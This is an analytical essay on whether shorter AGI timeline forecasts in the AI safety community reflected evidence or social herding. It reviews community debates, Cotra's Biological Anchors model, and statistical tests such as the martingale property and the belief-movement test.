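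By April 8, a pseudonymous LessWrong user had responded with *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The post cited those four results and gave a more than 30% chance that "extremely dangerous" AI was three to seven years away. An early version called it "quite likely" that a fast takeoff had begun and that AGI was two to five years away. The writer wanted leaders of the effective altruism movement to switch to campaigning among AI experts for limits on computing power.

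The writer argued that the new systems contained most of the parts of an AI that could plan and act in the real world, and that five years of research might be enough to join them together. When a reader asked for details, the writer gave only a hint, because a full explanation might help someone build such an AI. But if the reasons for a short timeline are too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't check them and have to decide whether to trust the person who holds them. Readers of Taylor's essay had argued about this dilemma three years earlier.

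The writer also told people who couldn't judge the results themselves not to change their estimates much, except in response to how many others agreed. That is sensible advice if the others judged independently, but it is likely to cause a cascade if they were also going by how many people agreed.

However, readers didn't all simply adopt short estimates. Some found the week's progress upsetting, but one had already expected AGI within about 15 years and said the news had only confirmed this. A non-expert asked what was supposed to be so surprising. In one case, deference to a respected person favored a longer timeline. This reader strongly disagreed that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and preferred the estimates of Holden Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060.

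In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022), posted on April 9, two skeptics offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. The milestones included scoring over 90% on MATH, winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and reliably unloading a dishwasher. One reader objected that a person could believe everything in the alarm post and still refuse the bet, since a 30% chance of dangerous AI doesn't imply even odds on the milestones. The alarm post's writer accepted the bet anyway. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

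The writer withdrew the call for an alarm on April 10, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived" and without clear goals. A reader's warning that a successful alarm would most likely produce hasty, badly aimed government policy seems to have prompted the decision. But the writer stood by the estimate of when roughly human-level AI would arrive, so the retraction was not an admission that the forecast had been a panic. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) joked that LessWrong was one of the few places where people could be "shamed for not being Bayesian enough".

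Besides the AI results, LessWrong readers were reacting to a despairing post about humanity's chances of surviving AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and probably the site's most influential writer, had published it at the start of the month. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that the date on Metaculus's easier AGI question had just moved sharply earlier. He listed DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla as possible causes, but felt there had been four or five equally exciting advances in the past decade.

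Alexander therefore wondered whether Yudkowsky's post had contributed. The post contained little new about timelines, but its emotional framing had affected people strongly, and many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong. An earlier LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had moved the forecast on a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. Alexander admitted to being rather panicked himself, and worried about an information cascade in an insular group with a very persuasive member.

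He didn't claim to know the answer, and the timing can't settle it, since the post and the results came out within days of each other. Even the effect of the earlier debate is ambiguous, because someone who changed their forecast after reading it may have been persuaded by the arguments rather than the famous names.

### The complaint in 2025

By 2025, short timelines were common enough in the community for critics to call them the default. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another former MIRI researcher, called them that in a comment on Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He accepted that people with short timelines could repeat statements that someone had originally made for a good reason. But he argued that many of them had the timeline first and picked up the statements afterwards, and had not come up with any of them by trying to work out when AGI would come.

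He expected people who had worked something out to be able to discuss it in an interesting way, with examples that survive questioning, open problems, and some idea of what would change their minds. He found that many people with short timelines couldn't. He also thought the consequences were serious. He had talked to more than five funders about human intelligence enhancement, a slower way to prepare for AGI, and all of them had dismissed it because they thought timelines were short.

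One person replied that most of his views on timelines came from other people, but that he had thought about their ideas and checked whether they seemed true. He also called o1 and o3 blatant evidence. This is a good reply, since nearly everyone learns the theory of evolution from someone else, and that doesn't make their belief in it mere conformity. But it doesn't settle how much checking people really do, which is what the disagreement is about. Benson-Tilsen was relying on his impressions from conversations, which other people can't easily verify.

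Another commenter said that people hold most beliefs on trust and that this usually works well. Benson-Tilsen answered that AGI forecasting is an unusually bad subject for it, because the uncertainty is large, the hype is strong, and much money and effort depends on the answer. He compared it to the origin of COVID-19. Some communities are sure the virus came from a market and others are sure it came from a laboratory, so the confidence of the people around someone is weak evidence for either origin.

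A critic on LessWrong made a similar complaint about the reception of METR's 2025 paper on time horizons. The critic was surprised to be apparently the only one raising what seemed a fairly obvious objection, and thought this reflected badly on the group's reasoning. A sympathetic reader suggested that fear was part of the explanation, because someone who believes that AGI may come in two years and kill everyone will find it hard to discuss the question calmly, and people in a close-knit community can reinforce one another's fear. The critic agreed, but regretted the post's combative tone.

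### When deference is reasonable

The main reply to this argument is that people should often defer. Suppose a forecaster judges questions like this correctly 60% of the time, and a friend at an AI company does so 80% of the time. The friend says "near", but the forecaster concludes "far" from her own evidence. If their errors are independent and she started at 50%, the odds in favor of "near" are (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6), or 8 to 3. She should therefore give "near" a 73% chance, and it would be a mistake to rely only on her own judgment.

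The friend may also know things that she can't, as OpenAI's staff did about GPT-4 before its release. An outsider who shortened their timeline because a well-placed friend had done so was responding to evidence about AI, even though it reached them as an opinion. So the fact that a belief spread socially doesn't show that it was false, or even that the people who adopted it were careless.

But this defends the individuals better than it defends the group. Everyone in the cascade model defers for good reasons, and the group still reaches the wrong answer 2 times in 7. Once the forecaster has adopted her friend's view, her agreement adds much less evidence than a second independent opinion would, so anyone who counts them as two separate opinions gives the friend too much weight. The number of people in the community with short timelines is therefore weak evidence that those timelines are right.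 It would be much better to count only the people who reached them independently, but that number is much harder to find out.

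## The case that social pressure kept estimates long until evidence overcame it

Herding may have made timelines too long, though people who worry about it usually assume that it made them too short. In 2020, a researcher who told a machine-learning professor that AGI was ten years away risked sounding like a crank, while one who said forty years didn't. If enough people leaned towards the safer answer, conformity had already made the community's timelines too long before they fell, and the fall was a late correction.

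One AI safety researcher has described feeling this pressure. In 2016 they gave about a 20% chance that scaling up deep learning would be enough for AGI, but their median date for AGI was still after 2035. They blamed this partly on not having thought it through and partly on academic peers, whose disapproval of putting even 20% on scaling made it harder to feel that AGI might come soon. This is a memory of private thoughts, so nobody can check it.

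### Ngo and Kokotajlo on which way the cascade ran

In *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away?* (mid-2021), Kokotajlo asked LessWrong readers with "long (i.e. 20+ year)" timelines what they expected from the coming decade. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the word "long" made a fairly radical position sound like the general consensus.

Kokotajlo replied that if people could call his timeline short, he could call 20 years long. The people whose views he respected had medians between about 2 and 40 years away, and he thought expecting AGI in 50 years or more was "pretty silly". Ngo pointed out that the most comprehensive investigation put the median 35 years away and gave a 35% chance that AGI was 50 or more years away. Surveys of machine-learning experts gave even later dates. Ngo had also seen almost no solid public defense of a median under 20 years.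 He worried about information cascades when someone presented such a view as the consensus without evidence others could check.

Kokotajlo denied that he was claiming a consensus, and suggested that they both give numbers instead of saying "short" and "long". Ngo agreed. But Kokotajlo also thought cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as long as they were, and that without them the community's timelines would be shorter on average.

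He gave three reasons. First, in a poll he had run, people's inside views implied earlier dates than their all-things-considered views. Second, people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so publicly, or were evasive about their arguments, because they feared spreading dangerous information. Third, the general public thought short timelines were crazier than long ones, so short timelines carried more stigma. He described the first two as weak evidence.

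Silence can make a group's timelines look longer even if nobody defers to anyone. Suppose seven people have median dates of 2028, 2032, 2038, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2080. The median of these is 2045, but if the two people with the earliest dates keep quiet, the median of the published dates is 2050. If those two later speak up, the published median moves five years earlier without anyone changing their mind. While they stay quiet, anyone who adjusts towards the published median ends up with a later date than if all seven had published.

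This could explain why ChatGPT led so many people to state shorter timelines even though informed people learned little from it. It made short timelines easier to admit to. But the earlier silence about them also supports Ngo's complaint about views that outsiders couldn't check.

Ngo and Kokotajlo may have been describing different groups. Someone who spent all day with Kokotajlo's friends might have felt pressure to predict AGI around 2030, while someone at an academic conference might have felt pressure to predict 2060 or to avoid discussing AGI at all.

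### The poll of inside views

The poll was about computing power rather than dates. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, March 1, 2021) asked readers how likely it was that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.

To help readers picture this, he described five projects that such computers would make possible. One was a game-playing network as large as a human brain, trained on tens of thousands of games and the whole internet. Another was a planet-sized virtual world in which intelligent creatures could evolve. He then asked readers to give their inside views, without adjusting for "peer disagreement, unknown unknowns, biases, etc."

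Kokotajlo's inside view was 99%, and his overall answer was 90%. A higher answer implies an earlier date, because less computing power is likely to be enough. Cotra's model in effect gave 50%. To raise that to 80% while keeping the shape of her distribution below the threshold, Kokotajlo multiplied the probabilities below it by 1.6. This raises a 30% chance by a given date to 48%, so the median moves from a little after 2050 to a little after 2040.

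In the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo said he was very surprised that everyone agreed with him. He had expected many answers around 10% or 20% and even more around 50%. If he had overestimated how much other people disagreed, they may have made the same mistake about one another. That could lead a group to keep deferring to a view that few of its members held.

But these people had chosen to read a long post by someone known for short timelines, and they answered after seeing five examples that made a high number feel natural. When Kokotajlo talked to more people, he found at least a few whose answers were below 80%, and he lowered his own answer from 90% to 80%.

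The gap between inside and overall views, which he cited to Ngo without giving figures, is even weaker evidence. An overall view allows for unknown unknowns as well as other people's opinions. Someone whose inside view is 99% has almost no room to move up, so any caution will lower their number and lengthen their timeline, while someone who starts at 5% will probably move up and shorten their timeline. If most readers started high, the poll would show longer overall timelines even if nobody felt pressure to conform.

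The poll also can't show whether deferring was a mistake. Kokotajlo said he "grudgingly" lengthened his timelines slightly because AI academics, economists and financial markets disagreed with him. He thought that respectability, fear of seeming weird and optimism distorted their views more than the opposite biases distorted his.

### Cotra's Biological Anchors report

The investigation Ngo cited was Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called *Biological Anchors*. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative model using only what researchers knew in 2020, and when someone could afford them.

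She based her guesses about the first number on biology. For several, she started from the computing power of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. For the highest, she counted the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. When she weighted the guesses by plausibility, the median was roughly 10³⁵, a trillion times the figure for GPT-3. She then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, spending would rise and algorithms would improve.

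Hadshar, who analyzed the model with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that Cotra's best guess was about a 46% chance by 2050. People usually quote her median as 2050, but Ngo found 2055 when he checked.

That was earlier than many outsiders expected. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar and the institute replaced some of Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, who had taken part in a 2022 tournament. This moved the median to about 2090. Anyone in the AI safety community who adjusted towards respected outside forecasters would therefore have ended up with a longer timeline, and a less accurate one if the shorter estimates are right.

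### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in an essay in December 2021. He thought that nobody could get a date for AGI from biology, and that if he had to say which way her estimate was wrong, it was too late. In December 2025 he accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford of reaching bad timelines by invalid reasoning, promoting them at the expense of saner views, and letting them control funding. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's view was representative and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based roughly on it.

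Yudkowsky compared the situation to a sinking ship. As a few passengers start listening to the person shouting about lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit announces that his analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking within a week. He thought institutions like to look daring while keeping their opinions well short of extreme. He noted that Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views and awarded the prizes to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk.

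He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, anyone with much shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding or had the funder's public backing. Evidence that the funder let staff disagree in conversation wouldn't count.

One person with direct knowledge replied that many Open Philanthropy staff had median estimates less than 30 years away, and that many had thought they could do more good in scenarios where AGI came early. This person's impression was that most AI safety money went towards those scenarios. If true, this answers the charge about funding, but the reply included no breakdown of grants.

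Other replies concerned a report by Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy researcher, that extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Someone who had worked on the model said that its main argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was basically finished before ChatGPT's release. Davidson had spent the year in between adding features, checking the results and answering feedback. This account suggests that he wasn't waiting for short timelines to become respectable, even though the report came out about two months after ChatGPT.

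The best evidence about Oxford comes from a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center there. Eight people drew their probability distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. The medians of their distributions were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a group median of 2034. These were written estimates rather than memories, and they contradict the claim that people at the institute generally expected AGI to be more than 30 years away.

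But they also give some support to Kokotajlo's side of the argument with Ngo, because the group's private estimates three years before GPT-3 were much shorter than the best-known published one. Another person recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. That would have kept short estimates out of public view, though for strategic reasons rather than out of embarrassment.

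The superforecasters' estimates are a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation, because if Open Philanthropy had simply adopted respectable opinion, it would have published an estimate much later than 2050. It may have compromised between its own judgment and outside opinion, but one person in the discussion suggested the simpler explanation that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

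Yudkowsky's own record is also inconclusive. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, but shortly after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that scaling it up wouldn't produce AGI and that getting there would take surprisingly long.

### One wrong parameter, or a convenient answer?

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, tried to find where Cotra's forecast had gone wrong. He thought most of it had held up remarkably well, including its assumption that progress would come mainly from computing power. The largest error was in its estimate of how fast algorithms improve, meaning how much less computation it takes each year to train an equally good model.

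Alexander used a 2025 review by John Crox that compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. "Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The last row of the table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a trillionfold at each rate.

| | Cotra and Davidson's assumption | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
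| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Years for a trillionfold increase | 22 | 12 |

Cotra's median was more than 22 years away partly because she expected spending to take decades to reach its highest levels. Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI when run with Epoch's figures.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, or improved about 1.7 times a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. She added that some readers might reasonably adjust toward a faster rate instead.

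A reader of Alexander's post suggested that social pressure might have fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. The reader argued that if she had correctly used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else to keep the date sounding reasonable. The reader was describing ordinary motivated reasoning, not accusing her of intending to deceive.

Alexander replied that his research had made him doubt this. Cotra had only one suitable study to work from, and most of her other assumptions were about right. The figures in the table partly support him. If she had used the study's 1.7 instead of 1.3, effective compute would have grown about 4.7 times a year, and a trillionfold increase would have taken 18 years instead of 22. Her adjustment therefore explains about 4 years of a 10-year error.

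But Cotra also had to judge numbers other than algorithmic progress. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision, which came before ChatGPT, had shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo had also put his own assumptions into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky responded that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, people start with an intuition and then look for numbers that fit it. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

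So Cotra could have reached an earlier date by reasonable steps, but it doesn't follow that social pressure stopped her. Early drafts would be much better evidence if they showed her changing an assumption after seeing the date it produced. The reader admitted that the hypothesis was worryingly hard to disprove.

### What would count against this explanation

After fast progress, it's easy to say that social pressure hid the truth. If AI had stalled in 2022, critics could have cited the same secrecy and private confidence as evidence that short timelines were a scam, as Jessica Taylor had in 2019. The explanation is weak unless it makes a prediction that could have proved false.

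If social pressure kept estimates long, people with little reason to fear stigma should have had shorter timelines or expected faster progress. The forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's contest had little reason to fear stigma, since they were predicting test scores, but they still badly underestimated progress in mathematics. This suggests that honest error was enough to make forecasters expect too little progress, at least on that kind of question.

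LessWrong is an even more direct test, because it was one of the places where short timelines carried the least stigma. The combined median from its summer 2020 thread was June 2047, only a few years earlier than Cotra's. Some people with short timelines may have stayed out of the thread to avoid giving away their reasons, but if stigma alone had kept estimates long, the gap should have been much larger.

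Private records from before 2020 would also count against the explanation if most of them gave dates around 2050, because that would mean people were saying what they believed, not hiding shorter estimates. The 2017 exercise in Oxford is evidence for the explanation, but it covers only eight people at one institute. Comparing private and public estimates from the same people in the same year would be a much better test.

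## What would tell herding apart from a response to evidence

A person's timeline can shift before or after a major AI release, and in either case the cause can be evidence or other people's opinions.

| | Evidence caused the shift | Other people's opinions caused the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Someone works out from the scaling laws that much better models are coming | Someone hears that clever friends expect AGI soon, and agrees with them |
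| After the release | Someone tries ChatGPT and finds it can do things they thought were years away | The release gets everyone talking about AGI, and someone moves towards the usual view |

There are examples of all four. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, wrote in May 2023 that he knew people who had really understood what the scaling laws meant, and had bet on it, before ChatGPT. An EA Forum user recalled asking over a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. They answered that smart people they trusted thought so. Barnett shortened his timelines after using the models himself. In *Is Metaculus slow to update*, a forecaster admitted revising his forecasts when a question became popular, usually toward the crowd's view.

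The date of a shift therefore gives the row of the table but not the column.

### Six tests

The table below shows what each of the three explanations predicts for six things that researchers could check.

| What to check | Evidence shortened timelines | Short estimates spread socially | Pressure had kept timelines long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves just after a release | Largest after the most surprising results | Largest after the most discussed results | Largest when a release makes short timelines respectable |
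| Moves when there is no new result | Rare | Followers move after prominent people | People reveal short estimates after a prominent person does |
| Spread between forecasters | Shrinks only as much as shared evidence explains | Shrinks further, around prominent people's dates | Starts too narrow, around late dates, then widens |
| Inside and all-things-considered views | Both move | All-things-considered views move more | Inside views are early from the start, and the others catch up |
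| Reaction to disappointing results | Timelines lengthen | Timelines barely lengthen | Timelines lengthen easily, at least until the pressure lifts |
| Later results | Support the new dates | Often show that the new dates were too early | Show that the old dates were too late |

### Release dates and prominent people

Checking whether forecasts moved just after a release requires time-stamped forecasts, preferably from individuals, because a few dozen people can move the Metaculus median on their own. The forecasts have to be compared within a few days of the release, since people soon read each other's reactions. Even then, an influential essay may come out in the same week as the results, as happened in April 2022.

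Comparing many releases is more useful. Researchers learned a lot from Chinchilla, which got little publicity, and little from ChatGPT, which got a lot. If forecasts moved much more after ChatGPT than after Chinchilla, that would support a social explanation, but not decisively, because ChatGPT also gave many people their first chance to try a good model.

Forecast changes in ordinary weeks matter too, because a big change is weak evidence for either explanation if big changes are common. One Metaculus user gave an 80% chance that the median date for general AI would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years and an 85% chance that it would move five years later, and both moves happened.

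People can react out of proportion to the news without copying each other. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone working alone might therefore make too much of a minor release and too little of GPT-3.

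To test whether followers change their timelines after prominent people do, researchers would need dated estimates from both groups and a list of AI results to show when nothing new had appeared. The best model is Da and Huang's *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), a study of Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Da and Huang could see whether each user had looked at other people's forecasts first. Users who had looked gave less weight to their own information, which made their individual forecasts more accurate but the average of everyone's forecasts less accurate. When influential users forecast above the current average, the final average tended to rise.

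This could still have been because the influential users knew something, or because the users who looked at other people's forecasts were the ones with little information of their own. So Da and Huang ran an experiment in which randomly chosen users had to forecast "blind", and could revise their forecasts after seeing other people's. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 companies and less accurate for 2. Estimize then hid the average from all users until they had made a forecast.

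A similar experiment on AGI would be harder to interpret, because most people in the AI safety community already know roughly what the others think. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people were treating one another's views as independent when those views all came from the same ten or so people. The same month, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey, *Deference on AI timelines*, about whom they deferred to most, and they most often named themselves.

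People may not know where their views come from, so this may be less reassuring than it seems. One reader of the results said that even when they thought they had their own view, it owed a lot to the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given. The survey is still useful for choosing which prominent people to study before checking who moved first. Otherwise, it would be easy to call whoever happened to move first a leader.

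A period without public results may also not be quiet inside the AI companies, as with GPT-4 in autumn 2022.

### Spread and inside views

Economists have used falling disagreement as a sign of herding. Ferderer and Freedman (2017) studied the Blue Chip panel of professional economic forecasters. Over two decades, the forecasters' disagreement about future GDP growth fell sharply while their average long-term forecast became less accurate. If better evidence had brought them together, their average forecast should have become more accurate. The accuracy of AGI forecasts can't be checked yet, so researchers would have to work out how much agreement the shared evidence should have produced.

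The same evidence can move two forecasters further apart on one measure and closer together on another. Suppose one gives the "scaling world" of the earlier example a 10% chance and the other gives it 40%. They then see a result that both consider six times as likely in the scaling world as in the slow world, so their probabilities rise to 40% and 80%. The gap between their probabilities grows from 30 points to 40, but the gap between their median dates shrinks from 22 years to 18.

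The ratio of their odds is a better measure, because it stays the same when they interpret the evidence in the same way. The second forecaster's odds were six times the first's both before the result (2:3 against 1:9) and after it (4:1 against 2:3). If the ratio had shrunk, either something other than the result would have brought them together or they would have disagreed about how strong the result was.

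People's stated uncertainty may also help tell the two apart. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* uses a mathematical model of experts who give full probability distributions, and shows that herding makes their central estimates too similar and their distributions too wide. Similar median dates with very wide ranges around them would fit this pattern.

Ideally, the same people would give both their inside views and their all-things-considered views repeatedly over several years. Kokotajlo's poll asked about inside views only once. In the EA Forum discussion *Broad timelines*, one forecaster said that he usually gives numbers close to his view before deferring to others, to avoid starting a cascade. Deferring raises his probability of a very early date but makes his median later, so other people's opinions don't explain why his median is early.

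He also said that he couldn't fully separate his inside view from his all-things-considered view, because his inside view came from talking to many different people. If someone's all-things-considered view moves by ten years and their inside view doesn't move, they are probably deferring. But if both move, the test doesn't show whether they thought it through or picked up their friends' arguments along with their timelines.

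### Bad news and later results

Someone who responds fairly to evidence should lengthen their timeline when AI does worse than they expected. Good and bad news shouldn't always move a timeline equally far, so unequal moves aren't enough to show herding. In the earlier two-world example, good news moves the forecaster's median by 32 years and bad news moves it by only 5.

She is being fair, because she thought the result had only a 20% chance of appearing. Her probability for the scaling world rises by 40 points one time in five and falls by 10 points four times in five, so the average change is zero. Researchers can use this test only if people write down, before a release, how likely they think the bad news is.

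Carlsmith remembers overhearing someone in 2018 say, about one possible danger from AI, that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. If someone treated timelines this way, news could shorten their timelines but never lengthen them. Kokotajlo lengthened his during 2025, so at least one prominent forecaster doesn't fit that description.

Early AGI would be only weak evidence that the community didn't herd, while a long delay would be fairly strong evidence that it did. A group in the simple cascade model is right 71% of the time. Suppose a group that pooled its evidence properly would be right 95% of the time. Then being right raises the odds that a group pooled its evidence by a factor of only 1.3, while being wrong raises the odds that it was in a cascade by a factor of nearly 6.

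### When the group changes

A change in who belongs to a group (a composition effect) can spoil any of these tests that use the group's median. For example, seven forecasters with median dates of 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2065 have a group median of 2050. If a famous model comes out and four newcomers who expect AGI in 2030 join the group, its median moves to 2040, although nobody has changed their mind.

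The release brought in the newcomers, so the drop in the group's forecast comes just after it, as it would if the release had persuaded the original members. But the newcomers may have arrived at their 2030 forecasts years earlier, for any reason. If forecasters with late dates leave at the same time, the spread of forecasts also shrinks, and the group appears to be herding.

Even tracking the same people over time doesn't completely remove the problem, because someone who has lost interest in AGI is less likely to publish a second estimate than someone who has become alarmed.

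### Why a steady trend can be rational

Critics sometimes use a simpler test and conclude that a group is updating too slowly if its estimates keep moving in the same direction. After the Metaculus date for AGI moved earlier in April 2022, Yudkowsky complained about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions".

This criticism relies on the martingale property, the rule that a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals her present one. If she expects her probability to be higher next month on average, she should raise it today. But the rule only concerns the average, so she can be almost certain which way her probability will move and still have no reason to change it now. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that her probability will rise by 1 point and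 a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

Gregory Lewis argued on the EA Forum in 2022 that most rational forecasts behave a little like this. That January, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning the French presidential election. Someone who agrees should expect most news to be good for Macron, because she thinks he will probably win. In Lewis's example, good news raises her forecast to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, these changes balance on average, but her forecast will usually creep upwards.

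Deadlines have a similar effect. The chance of rolling at least one zero in ten throws of a ten-sided die is 65%. If no zero comes up, the chance falls to 61% after one throw, 57% after two, and eventually 0% after the tenth. Lewis thought that forecasts should move up and down evenly only in fairly special cases, such as when the forecaster is close to 50%. He concluded that a steady trend is a very unreliable sign of irrationality.

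One reader partly disagreed, because slow forecasters produce more steady trends than rational ones. He guessed that seeing such trends on Metaculus roughly doubled the odds that forecasters were updating slowly rather than rationally, but admitted he had made the number up.

*Is Metaculus slow to update* looked for slowness in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If forecasters were slow, a rise one day should predict another rise the next. Overall, a rise tended to predict a fall, probably because random ups and downs tend to cancel out. On the questions with the most forecasters, one day's change had a slight positive correlation with the next day's, perhaps 0.1. But daily changes are weak evidence about slowness over months or years, which is what critics of AGI forecasts usually have in mind.

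Lewis's argument also fits the AGI case less well than it might seem. It implies that forecasters will usually move towards the answer they already think more likely. Someone who gave AGI by 2036 a 20% chance in 2020 should have expected that probability to fall in most years. If it rose year after year, the rise needs another explanation, such as surprising evidence, slowness to update or the influence of her friends.

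### Carlsmith on predictable updating

Carlsmith's essay is about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but much of it also applies to timelines. He points out that a rational person should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that her probability will rise to *x* times its current value. The forecaster who gave AGI by 2036 a 20% chance should have given herself at most a 1 in 3 chance of ever reaching 60%.

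It isn't unusual for one person to be on the wrong side of those odds, or for a whole community to be if its members were all reacting to the same few AI models.

Carlsmith thought he had broken the rules himself. In an earlier report, he had given a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which implies a risk of only about 8% once such AI existed. When he imagined actually facing it, he expected to be far more frightened than that, so he decided that 5% had been too low.

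He blamed a gap between what he knew and what he intuitively expected. He knew about the scaling laws and expected language models to improve quickly, yet when he tried the latest ones, part of him was still surprised. He suspected this was a mistake, because he already had the information and his intuitions hadn't reflected it. A shift like his would pass the test of timing because it came just after a release, but the release mostly made him feel the force of evidence he had known about for years.

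He also describes a case in which someone should expect to become more worried. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She will probably find no sign there, which will raise her estimate to 10%. But a rise to 50% would need some other explanation.

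### A median date recedes when nothing happens

If a year ends without AGI, that year is no longer a possible date, and the median of the remaining dates is later than before. Election forecasts don't have this complication.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to a half after about 13.5 years, so at the start of 2026 her median arrival date is the middle of 2039. If 2026 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median is still 13.5 years away, which is now the middle of 2040. It moves one year later with each year that passes this way.

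She can predict this and still be rational. Her average date for AGI does satisfy the martingale property. It is year 20, counting 2026 as year 1. There is a 95% chance that it becomes year 21 and a 5% chance that AGI arrives in year 1, and the average of these is still 20. Her median doesn't have to satisfy the property. She should expect it to move about four months later, even after accounting for the chance that AGI arrives in 2026.

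The shape of the distribution affects how fast the median recedes. If every year from 2028 to 2040 were equally likely, the median would recede by half a year for each year that passed without AGI. If the forecaster were unsure of the yearly chance, it would recede by more than a year, because each year without AGI would make a low yearly chance more plausible.

A forecaster who predicted in both 2020 and 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2040 may have responded to a good deal of evidence for faster progress. If she had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI and seen no new evidence, her forecast would have moved to 2044.

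### How much movement is too much?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test from the martingale property. The test works for any event that either happens or doesn't, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what the right response to the evidence was. "Movement" is the sum of the squared changes in probability. A forecaster who starts at probability *p* has uncertainty *p*(1 − *p*), and the martingale property implies that her total movement will, on average, equal this by the time the answer is known.

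For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0%, for a movement of 0.0625. These two movements average 0.1875.

Someone's probability of AGI by 2035 might go from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and up to 50% again. Each change of 0.3 adds its square, 0.09, so her total movement is 0.27. When she started at 20%, the expected total by the time she learned the answer was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so she has already exceeded it. If she is at 50% when she learns the answer, the move to 0% or 100% will add 0.25 and bring the total to at least 0.52.

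This looks excessive, but one path proves little, because 0.16 is only an average. Some rational people will get misleading evidence and have to change their minds several times. Augenblick and Rabin derived a formula for how much movement a rational person would have less than a 5% chance of reaching. For someone starting at 20%, it gives about 2.2, or roughly two dozen swings of 30 points. A single path can't show that someone moved too little, either. If a disaster has a small chance of happening each day and never does, a rational person's forecast will change only in tiny steps.

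The test is much more powerful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement in the forecasts than there should have been. This suggests forecasters tend to overreact, at least on questions like those.

The test needs probabilities for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035. A series of expected dates could jump back and forth by decades and still be rational, because we can't tell how large a jump is too large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. The test also can't detect copying, since someone who copied every forecast of a perfectly rational friend would show the same rational movement as the friend.

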